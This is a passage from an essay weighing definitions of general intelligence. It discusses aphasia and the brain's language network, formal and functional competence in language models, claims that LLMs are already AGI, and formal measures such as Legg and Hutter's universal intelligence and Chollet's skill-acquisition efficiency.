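In *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, Murphy and Woolnough (2024) argue that an earlier review by Fedorenko and others relies too much on fMRI to decide what is specific to language, and treats the language network as more uniform than it is. fMRI is slow and averages over many cells, so it could miss a brief contribution from a small part of the network. The aphasia cases suggest that such a contribution isn't essential, because if it were, people who had lost most of the network would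 fail the tasks.

Scans can also mislead by showing activity in a brain network that a task doesn't require. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, found that the language network responds when healthy people think about the meaning of events without words. They then tested two people with global aphasia, neither of whom could name any pictures aloud, and concluded that the task doesn't require the network. Healthy people may put things into words out of habit. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025), a study of native signers, similarly argues that supposedly non-verbal tests, such as arranging pictures into a story, involve language internally. Most people may well do these tests that way, but this doesn't explain how someone with very little language does them.

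### Chomsky's view of outward expression

Noam Chomsky is the best-known defender of the view that language is mainly for thought. One of his arguments is that ambiguity seems a poor feature in a system for communicating, yet most words have several meanings and many sentences have more than one possible structure. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity would be odder in a system for thinking, since our thoughts don't seem ambiguous to us. Someone who thinks of walking to the bank knows whether she means a riverbank. In communication, ambiguity can be useful because context usually makes the meaning clear, so a language can use the same short words for many things. Fedorenko and colleagues mention an artificial language whose designers tried to remove ambiguity, which made it too complicated for people to learn.

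In *Resurrections and Insurrections in the Neurobiology of Language*, Murphy (2026) defends Chomsky against the evidence from aphasia. He says Chomsky claimed only that language is part of thought, not all of it. He argues that concluding from aphasia that language isn't a system of thought is like concluding that vision isn't a sense because blind people can still hear and smell. He thinks grammar gives us thoughts that are otherwise hard or impossible to reach, such as those about what would have happened if things had been different, and that tests like card sorting are too simple to reveal the loss of such thoughts in people with aphasia.

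Murphy's example is a row of balls coloured white, yellow, green, blue, green, green, orange and green. Asked for "the third green ball", English speakers choose the one just before the orange ball, not the third ball in the row, which is also green. They do this because they group the words as "third" plus "green ball". He argues that grammar here directs thought rather than merely helping it.

The comparison with blindness is fair, so the aphasia studies can't show that language contributes nothing to thought. But a blind person still perceives much of the world, and by the same comparison a person without language still thinks. The example of the balls shows that a phrase can give a precise instruction, but it doesn't show that the thought requires the phrase. Researchers could test this by marking the third green ball in several rows, without using words, then checking whether someone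 with severe aphasia picks the right ball in a new row. The number-list games already involve something similar.

The two camps disagree about whether an inner grammar produces some of our thoughts, but neither holds that thinking consists in expressing meanings to other people, so neither supports defining general intelligence by expression. Chomsky treats putting language into speech or signs as secondary to its use in thinking. Murphy ranks communication lower still, because it is only one use of outward expression. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull holds that language creates thoughts and is mainly for communicating with oneself. Fedorenko's side holds that thinking happens outside the brain's language areas and that language conveys the results.

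### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Mahowald, Blank, Fedorenko and colleagues used the findings about the brain to judge LLMs. They distinguish two kinds of competence. The first, formal linguistic competence, is the ability to get the form of language right. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. They use a plural verb in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the nearest noun is singular. They also know that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine.

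Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities that aren't specific to language, including reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Telling a boy "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" takes formal competence to build the sentence, but also knowledge of the law and a small inference.

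Mahowald and colleagues warn against inferring that something good at language must be good at thinking, or that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of language. Critics made the second mistake when they dismissed LLMs as models of grammar for lacking common sense.

In April 2024, they judged that LLMs were close to human level in formal competence, at least in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. That judgment covered GPT-4 and its predecessors and is now dated. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, described markedly better reasoning in newer models, which they attributed to intensive further training.

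The order in which language models gained the two abilities is still informative, because for a while they also had fluent language without much thought. Mahowald and colleagues compare how successive models completed a sentence about the meaning of life. A network from the mid-2010s completed it with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", and its text soon lost all grammar. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, such as "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". Reasoning improved years later, after models became larger and were trained for it.

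### Circuits inside language models

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might need separate mechanisms for the two competences, like those in people, to use language as people do. Designers could build in the separation, or it could emerge in training. Hanna and colleagues looked for this separation in five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The models had roughly 2 to 8 billion adjustable values each and had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

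They gave each model ten tasks. The five formal ones included making a verb agree with its subject, forming the plural of an invented word ("one trult", "two trults"), and knowing that roses are a type of flower. The five functional ones included naming the capital of France, remembering which box holds the apple, and giving a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842. For each task, they looked for a *circuit*, the smallest set of connections inside the model that can do nearly all the work. The method, for verb agreement, goes roughly as follows:

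1. Give the model "The keys on the cabinet" and measure how strongly it prefers plural verbs such as "are" to singular ones such as "is".
2. Give it "The key on the cabinet", which should reverse the preference, and record the signals inside the model.
3. Estimate how much the original preference would change if each connection carried its signal from the second prompt instead. There are too many connections to test one at a time, so this step uses a mathematical approximation.
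4. Keep the connections that matter most, put the second prompt's signals into all the others, and measure the preference again. The circuit is the smallest set that recovers at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts.

If the preference for plural verbs is 0.8 with the first prompt and −0.8 with the second, a candidate circuit that produces 0.6 has recovered 1.4 of the 1.6 difference, or 87.5%, which is enough. On average, the circuit for verb agreement used only 0.71% of a model's connections, and the one for remembering the colours of objects used only 3%.

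Hanna and colleagues then compared the circuits by overlap and cross-task performance. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. Cross-task performance is how well a model does one task using only the circuit for another. A score of 1 equals the full model's performance, and 0 equals its performance on the misleading prompt.

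| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The formal circuits overlapped little with each other or with the functional ones. If the models had something like the brain's language network, the formal circuits should overlap a lot with each other and very little with the functional ones. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are almost the same task. When Llama did bare sums like "25 + 3 =", the circuit it used overlapped with the formal ones about as little as the other functional circuits did, so the small overlap between formal and functional circuits was not simply due to the functional tasks being in English.

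Cross-task performance gave some support to a separation between formal and functional tasks. Circuits for one formal task could do a little of the other formal tasks and almost none of the functional ones. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could do them, all five formal tasks formed one group, separate from the functional tasks. The separation was clearer when they analysed whole components or single neurons instead of connections. But a typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, so the formal tasks rely on many small, partly similar mechanisms rather than a single mechanism for grammar.

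The functional tasks were also very easy, each needing only a word or number as the answer rather than a proof or a plan. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it. Their method also could not handle larger models. The results are evidence about how small models store simple skills, and may not apply to the much larger systems that now solve hard problems over many steps.

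### From brains to machines

A criterion of general intelligence has to apply to anything generally intelligent, including people. Someone with severe aphasia who can find hidden rules, manage money and understand what others believe has far more general intelligence than a conversation with them would suggest. The ability to converse therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence, in people or machines.

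Language and reasoning use different parts of the brain because of how human brains develop. A network trained on text might instead learn grammar and reasoning together and use the same parts for both, as some researchers argue LLMs do. If they are right, damaging a model's language might also damage its reasoning, but it would still be true that people with aphasia can reason.

The human evidence also doesn't show that an LLM's fluent text has no reasoning behind it. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, distrusts such text because engineers have optimised the models to sound thoughtful, a concern much like Maudlin's about imitation apples. But Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same applies to any problem whose answer we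 can check without relying on the surrounding prose.

Separate abilities can also depend on each other to develop. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people put much of their scientific and everyday knowledge into words, so a model can learn it from words even if it isn't linguistic knowledge. People also learn this way. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, write that our knowledge far exceeds our personal experience largely because of language. Most people with aphasia who still reason well had learned from what others said and wrote for decades before they lost the ability to understand it.

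## The case that mastering language brings general ability

If people can learn so much from words, a machine that learned from enough of them might gain general ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist who used to direct research at Google, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that this had already happened. They predicted that people would one day recognise the LLMs of the time as the first true examples of AGI, even though those models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

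The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Predicting text well on every subject takes knowledge of those subjects and an ability to reason about them.
2. People can put almost any information task into words, and can give the answer in words.
3. A system that predicts text well can therefore take on almost any such task, including tasks that nobody trained it for.
4. A system that performs competently on tasks nobody trained it for is general, even if it has many flaws.
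5. The G in AGI stands for generality, not for a high level of skill, so such a system is AGI.

The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, also concludes that AGI has arrived and likewise bases this on the word "general". Sloan argues that landmark systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, each had one purpose, and that language models did too at first, but training them at very large scale produced something broader.

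### What it takes to predict a word

Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. AI researchers applied the term to text prediction, at first as a reason for pessimism. In *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera and MIT Press, 2025), Agüera y Arcas recalls starting work in 2015 on the software that suggests the next word on Android phones. He says everyone assumed it would stay mediocre, because doing the job properly would require AGI.

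He gives some unfinished sentences to show why. One begins "After Ballmer's retirement, the company elevated", and continuing it requires knowing who succeeded Steve Ballmer at Microsoft. Another needs the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies, which is about 3.9 million, since the mountain is 5,895 metres high and an American penny is 1.52 millimetres thick. In a third, a shipping container holds either 436 twelve-packs or 240 24-packs, and the writer is about to say which is better. The 24-packs are better because the container then holds 5,760 cans instead of 5,232. In the last, Jen has not gone outside for days since her dog died, so her friends decide to do something. A sensible ending depends on what the friends think Jen is feeling.

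Anyone can rewrite a written test as text with the answers missing, so predicting the next word seems to include every task that people can do at a keyboard. But most words are much easier to predict than test answers. A program that only counts which words follow which can predict "Dumpty" after "Humpty". If 95% of the words in a text are easy and 5% are hard, a program that gets every easy word right and guesses among five options for each hard one will be right 96% of the time. That is accurate enough for a useful phone keyboard, even though the program understands nothing. A network that already predicts the easy words can improve only by getting better at the hard ones, which may explain why larger networks learn more from the same task.

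This makes the link between prediction and reasoning plausible, but only for very good prediction. Even if a perfect predictor would need general intelligence, we don't know how much of it an imperfect one has. The network also learns to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. If most writers repeat the same mistake about Napoleon's height, the network will predict their text best by repeating it too.

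Past predictions are another reason for caution. Mitchell (2024) recalls that scholars once expected chess, translation and conversation each to require general human-level intelligence, but machines then managed all three without it. The same could happen with text prediction. The case that text prediction requires general intelligence is stronger than it was for chess, though, because a text can include questions about other subjects, such as tax law.

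Agüera y Arcas changed his mind because of LaMDA, a Google model from 2021. He told MIT's Poggio Lab that he had not expected next-word prediction to produce general intelligence, and that he knew nobody in 2015 who did. LaMDA was "really dumb" compared with today's models, but it could write a short working program that was not in its training text, explain why a joke was funny, and use a new term after he defined it.

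### Learning a task from the prompt

Using a new term straight away is an example of *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt (the text a user gives it) and not from its training. The user can show a few examples, such as three sentences each followed by a rhyming summary, and then supply a fourth sentence to summarize. The user can also just describe the task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig illustrate this with an invented word, "equiantonyms", for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. "Love" and "hate" are equiantonyms, as are "open" and "shut", but "big" and "small" are not.

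The network's adjustable values don't change. The definition becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so it influences the probabilities the network computes for every later word. With earlier systems, engineers had to collect and label examples of each new task and train a network on them. In-context learning extends the range of tasks to anything someone can describe, including tasks the designers never thought of.

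In *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a podcast discussion of the essay, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna (2023) object that it is misleading to speak of learning from few examples or none, because the model has already had massive training. This is true, but people also rely on prior learning. Someone who learns a card game in five minutes has usually played others.

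How new the task really is matters more. "Equiantonyms" was a new word in 2023, but a model's training text contains many opposites and many words with their letters counted. The essay has also been online ever since, so the training text of later models probably includes the word itself. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) raises a similar worry about exams. Outsiders don't know how many law exams were in GPT-4's training data, so they can't tell what its results on such exams mean.

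What a model learns in context also lasts only as long as it stays in the context window, the text that the network can take into account at once, as Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out in *AI Is Evolving*. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that a leading model's window now holds roughly the whole of *The Lord of the Rings*, far more than a person can keep in mind. He had seen people hope that longer windows would become a long-term memory, but they have not. Models do worse as the window fills up, and may go wrong when a user tells them to stop doing something or to change direction. In-context learning has no equivalent of the lasting skill a person gains by spending a year learning a trade.

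### Accepting a request and carrying it out

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that LLMs "can perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the performance. They require competence to rule out cases like a toy that answers "yes" or "no" at random, which will accept any yes-or-no question but which nobody would call general. But competence is a matter of level, so a definition that was supposed to depend on generality alone also needs a minimum level, and they never say what it is.

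Marcus and Davis thought the claim was obviously false. In 2023, LLMs could not reliably count, follow the rules of chess or multiply five-digit numbers. They also listed tasks that involve only language, such as checking whether a claim is true, understanding a full-length book and cross-examining a hostile witness.

Some of these examples are now badly out of date. *AI Is Evolving*, from 2025, gives scores between 3.3% and 18.8% for the leading models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions by experts in more than 100 fields. Scores have risen a great deal since then, which is strong evidence that the systems have improved but can't show that the 2023 models were already AGI. If anything, such a large improvement makes it more important to say how much competence AGI requires.

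Marcus and Davis called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". They asked Shane Legg, who had proposed the name "artificial general intelligence", and took his diplomatic answer to mean that he also thought it lowered the standard for AGI. Marcus had earlier defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig prefer a scorecard with many dimensions to a yes-or-no verdict, although their title gives such a verdict. Mitchell cites the announcement that AGI is "already here" as an example of how freely people use a term whose meaning is still in dispute.

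Agüera y Arcas and Manyika make the same complaint about the critics. They say that critics used to compare AI with any individual person and now, without saying so, expect it to match the best expert in each field. No single person has such a wide range of skills. They believe that an AI researcher from 2002 who tried a current model would say without hesitation that AGI had arrived. Their argument is a fair reply to someone who demands expert performance at everything, but a weaker reply to Marcus, because reliability is an ordinary requirement. We expect even an average bookkeeper not to make up invoices.

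ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945, shows that a machine can be general without being very good. Some earlier calculating machines had much narrower uses, but people could program ENIAC with loops and conditional instructions. Although it was slow, unreliable and awkward to use, historians can still call it the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect the models of 2023 to have a similar place in history.

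However, computers are general in an exact sense that does not carry over to LLMs. Any programmable computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation, so a slow one eventually gets the same answer as a fast one. A weak LLM may give a wrong answer, and more time won't necessarily correct it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also note that neural networks can in theory approximate any function that a computer can compute, but a particular network may not have learned the weights this requires. Nobody thinks ENIAC was intelligent, even though it could have run an LLM, extremely slowly, if it had enough memory.

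Marcus and Davis raise a different doubt, about whether unplanned abilities show intelligence. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, but the chips turned out to be good for training neural networks too. Physicists wanted the Web for sharing papers, and people now also use it for shopping. These unexpected uses don't make either technology intelligent. The comparison is not very close, though, because people had to build online shops before anyone could shop on the Web, whereas an LLM can take on a new task as soon as someone describes it.

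Bender and Hanna argue that answering questions, telling stories and summarising are all the same task for an LLM, which only continues a string of text that people then interpret. This does not count against generality, since a computer also does only one kind of thing, following instructions. Bender's more useful complaint is that labels such as "explaining" and "making decisions" are too vague to test. To test whether a system can explain something, we have to specify its input, what a good answer would be and how to score it.

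### Tasks that resist words

Agüera y Arcas admits in the Antikythera book that "at a keyboard" is an enormous caveat. The phrase covers any job that people could do from home during the pandemic, but not walking the dog or folding laundry. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A text-only system could not grease the car or have the fight. According to Mitchell, researchers narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks" after they discovered that a robot that can fix plumbing is much harder to build than a program that can beat people at chess. The narrower definition is convenient, but there is also a good argument for it, since a person who becomes completely paralysed does not lose general intelligence.

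Some tasks are hard to put into words even though they don't require a body. Most people can recognise a friend in a crowd but could not describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to pick them out. In other cases, part of the problem is working out what the task is, as in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without verbal instructions.

A more serious objection is that a system can't learn enough from text. In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. Language conveys only a small part of what people know, in compressed form, and readers fill in the rest from experience. Much of that experience, such as how objects move and what they feel like, is never written down, and other animals have a good deal of it without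 language.

A few months earlier, Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, had defended learning from text against a similar objection. He told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", then asked what broke, and LaMDA said the bottle. When he said that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin broke. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the right answer depends on knowing which things are fragile, which a model could learn from the many stories about accidents on the Web. But the test is easy, because bottles and violins break more often than bowling balls in writing too. A program could get both answers right from which words tend to appear together, without any idea of how objects fall.

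He also cites Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and wrote vividly about colour. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle breeze, associations she had learned from other people's words. But Keller could feel a cheek and a breeze, so her writing is evidence that language can make up for one or two missing senses, not that it can make up for all of them.

Developers have since trained many models on images and sound as well as text, so the original question is now hard to settle. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe related networks that combine vision, language and action to control robots and cars. The broad abilities of models that learned mainly from text are evidence against the idea that text can teach only superficial things. But if a machine needs pictures and practice at moving before it can fold laundry, Browning and LeCun were right about that part of intelligence, and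 language is "AGI-complete" only if we exclude that part from general intelligence.

### Text prediction and later training

Even for tasks done at a keyboard, the abilities of the best models of 2026 come from more than text prediction. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika write that developers usually train models further to improve particular skills, but that most training is still generic. After seeing LaMDA, Agüera y Arcas thought that only more scale and some "tweaking" were still needed.

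Training on problems with checkable answers may do more than that. A model makes many attempts at a maths problem, for example, writing out its steps each time. A program checks the final answers, and the training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct ones more likely. The model can therefore improve without a human solution to copy. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had learned only to predict text. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 71.0% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, up from 15.6% before this training.

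Text prediction may have contributed more than the remainder. The later training works by rewarding success, so it can't start unless the model sometimes succeeds. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that, when models had up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, those without the later training solved at least as many problems as those with it. In the models they tested, the later training seems mostly to have made rare successes common. Newer models have had much more of it, so the balance may have changed. Still, a model that finds the answer once in 300 attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, is not competent in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense.

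So mastering language probably made the later training possible, but did not bring the whole ability by itself. This training also works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and helps less with judging a witness or consoling Jen. That is one likely reason today's models are what Agüera y Arcas calls "jagged", meaning much better at some things than at others.

### Language as a route

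Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warn against mistaking fluency for intelligence. They call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously only because he looks like someone they should. They recall that Mitsuku, an older chatbot, could occasionally fool judges by abruptly changing the subject and producing a coherent passage. LLMs no longer depend on prepared text, but they still benefit from our assumption that a grammatical reply comes from an intelligent source. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put more trust in questions that a system can't answer from memory, especially those that introduce a new idea and require using it.

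They also refuse to require that an AGI work in any particular way. They think passing a well-constructed test should be enough, and that researchers should improve the test if something plainly unintelligent passes. Block, who held that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, would disagree. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than we do after reading far less. This could be a requirement about how to build an AGI, but it could equally be a performance test that measures how much a system can learn from limited material.

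For Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, the criterion is success at an open-ended range of tasks. Training on language is one way to achieve it, and language is also a convenient medium for setting the tasks and receiving the answers. Other kinds of training may also work, since Agüera y Arcas and Manyika say that broad abilities can come from learning to model "language, sound, vision or anything else". Agüera y Arcas accepts that people can lose their language and still do maths, and claims only that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in LLMs. He and Norvig would have to call a system AGI if it learned entirely from video and could do everything today's LLMs can, but not if it spoke fluently and failed at every unfamiliar task.

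## General problem-solving as the criterion

Under the third definition, a system is generally intelligent if it can reach goals in many different situations, including ones nobody prepared it for, whether or not it can talk about them. The definition doesn't specify how many situations are enough or which ones count, and researchers have been trying to make it more exact since the 1950s.

### One method for every problem

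In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon (1958) described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and searched for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation couldn't be applied yet, making it applicable became a new goal.

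*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows the program, GPS, working on a small logic problem. In everyday words, GPS has to turn "It is raining, and if the bus isn't running, the taxi is" into "The taxi or the bus is running, and it is raining". The program has a list of rules for rewriting sentences without changing what they imply.

1. The two halves are in the wrong order, so GPS swaps them. The part about rain now comes last, as it should.
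2. The first half contains "if" where the goal has "or". GPS tries one rule for changing such words, finds that making it fit would be no easier than the original problem, and gives up on it.
3. Another rule turns "if not A, then B" into "A or B". This produces "The bus or the taxi is running, and it is raining".
4. The bus and the taxi are in the wrong order, so GPS swaps them. The result is identical to the goal, and the program stops.

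The method is not specific to logic. A textbook passage collected by Taylor & Francis calls the General Problem Solver (GPS) the first program to separate knowledge about problems from the strategy for solving them. According to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*, GPS could in principle solve any problem that someone could write in a certain logical notation as a path from starting points to a conclusion.

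For each new kind of problem, people had to supply GPS with the possible states, the operations, and a list of which operations reduce which differences. Before GPS could work on a flat tyre, a person had to represent the tyre, the jack and the spare as symbols, which already involved much of the thinking. Large problems also have too many paths to search. If there are ten possible operations at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, and noticing differences rules out only some of them. According to the Taylor & Francis passage, GPS "was never able to solve real-world problems". It was general only in form, because it used one procedure for every problem but the range of problems it could handle depended on how much people had prepared.

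### Success in every possible environment

A definition can be based on results alone, regardless of method. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took this approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg had proposed the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier. The two started from an informal definition, drawn from many others, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, a fly or a program.

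In their framework, the agent sends the environment an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. An agent that keeps track of the results will do better if the coins are biased, because it can change its guess.

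Success in a single environment may be luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty banknotes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has noticed this and says yes, whereupon the man shoots him. A player too dim to have seen the pattern might have said no and lived. The measure therefore adds up an agent's results over all environments:

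Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence", a single number.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string has a high one because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.
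- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The environments have to be weighted, because there are infinitely many of them and a sum that counted them all equally would be infinite or meaningless. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as the first four terms, but its fifth term is 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the answer scored as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

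The measure ranks some simple agents as we would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still, because it will give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Deep Blue scores very low because it fails at everything except chess, which has a small weight because it is complex.

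### How a specialist can win

Deep Blue's low score depends partly on that last detail. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the simplest and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets 0.6 in each.

| Environment's complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
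| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.25 | 0.197 |

The specialist scores higher than the generalist, even though it fails in two of the three environments. To beat it, the generalist would need to score more than 0.76 in every environment. If the specialist had succeeded only in the 6-bit environment, it would have scored about 0.016. So the measure penalises a narrow agent that does something complicated, such as playing chess, much more than one that does something trivial.

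This example exaggerates the effect, because it has only one environment at each level. In the full sum, complex environments far outnumber simple ones, so together they count for more than they do here. But the weights add up to at most 1, so some finite list of environments accounts for 99% of the total, and an agent could get nearly the maximum score by doing well on that list alone. The activities people find hardest to automate, such as running a hospital or bringing up a child, would take very long programs to describe. If one environment takes 1,000 bits more to describe than another, success in it counts 2^1000 times less. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how a person would score, and suggest the score might not be much higher than that of some learning programs.

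They also accept that an enormous table of prepared answers, like Block's, would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments, which is another consequence many people would reject. "We simply do not care," they write, whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure that a description is the shortest, we would have to know that no shorter program produces the same result, and we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A computer could get closer and closer to an agent's score, but nobody would know how close it was.

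Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although they can only check for particular regularities and might miss a deeper one. This is a good reply, because if researchers defined randomness as passing ten particular checks, someone could write a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed all ten. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest using a sample of environments and a complexity measure that includes a program's running time, which makes the measure computable.

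The other, more serious difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language we write it in. If another language gave the three environments above complexities of 6, 4 and 2 bits, the specialist would score 0.016 and the generalist would still score 0.197. This would reverse their ranking even though neither of them had changed.

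Mathematicians can often ignore the choice of machine, because changing it never changes the complexity of anything by more than a fixed number of bits, and a few hundred bits hardly matter in a description of a million. But in this measure the complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious this problem can be, using Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI. The agent considers every environment consistent with what has happened so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible score under the 2007 measure.

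That holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed routine, but gives no further reward after any departure from it. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has a very short program, so AIXI assigns it a very high probability. AIXI then keeps to the routine unless the routine yields almost no reward, and so never gets evidence that departing from it would have been harmless. If the routine is a bad one, AIXI scores close to the minimum on the original measure. For any routine that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is also a machine on which that routine scores close to the maximum.

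Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one that would exclude them. Ordinary programs need to be only slightly longer to run on these machines, by about 10 bits if AIXI abandons the routine only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Requiring the machine to have a short translation into some standard machine leaves open which standard to use. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", although Hutter had helped to invent the measure.

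*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. I would distinguish two uses of the razor. It may be sensible to prefer simple explanations of what we see, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments shows more intelligence than success in complicated ones, so someone has to decide which environments matter.

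### Skill and how a system came by it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that for now the only range we can sensibly use is the tasks that matter to people. His larger disagreement with Legg and Hutter is about whether success at tasks measures intelligence. He thinks we can't infer anything about a system's intelligence from its skill at a task, however great, until we know how it acquired that skill.

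Developers can make a program more skilled at a task without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution down as a program, the program solves the puzzle using the engineer's intelligence. With training data, a program can play almost any video game well by storing millions of situations with a good response to each and looking up the nearest match, if it has stored enough of them. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

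Skill at chess, like passing the bar exam, is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine, because a person has to learn chess, probably using abilities that also help with learning other things. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine, unless the task is to acquire a broad range of new skills.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For each task, the score is roughly

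skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience),

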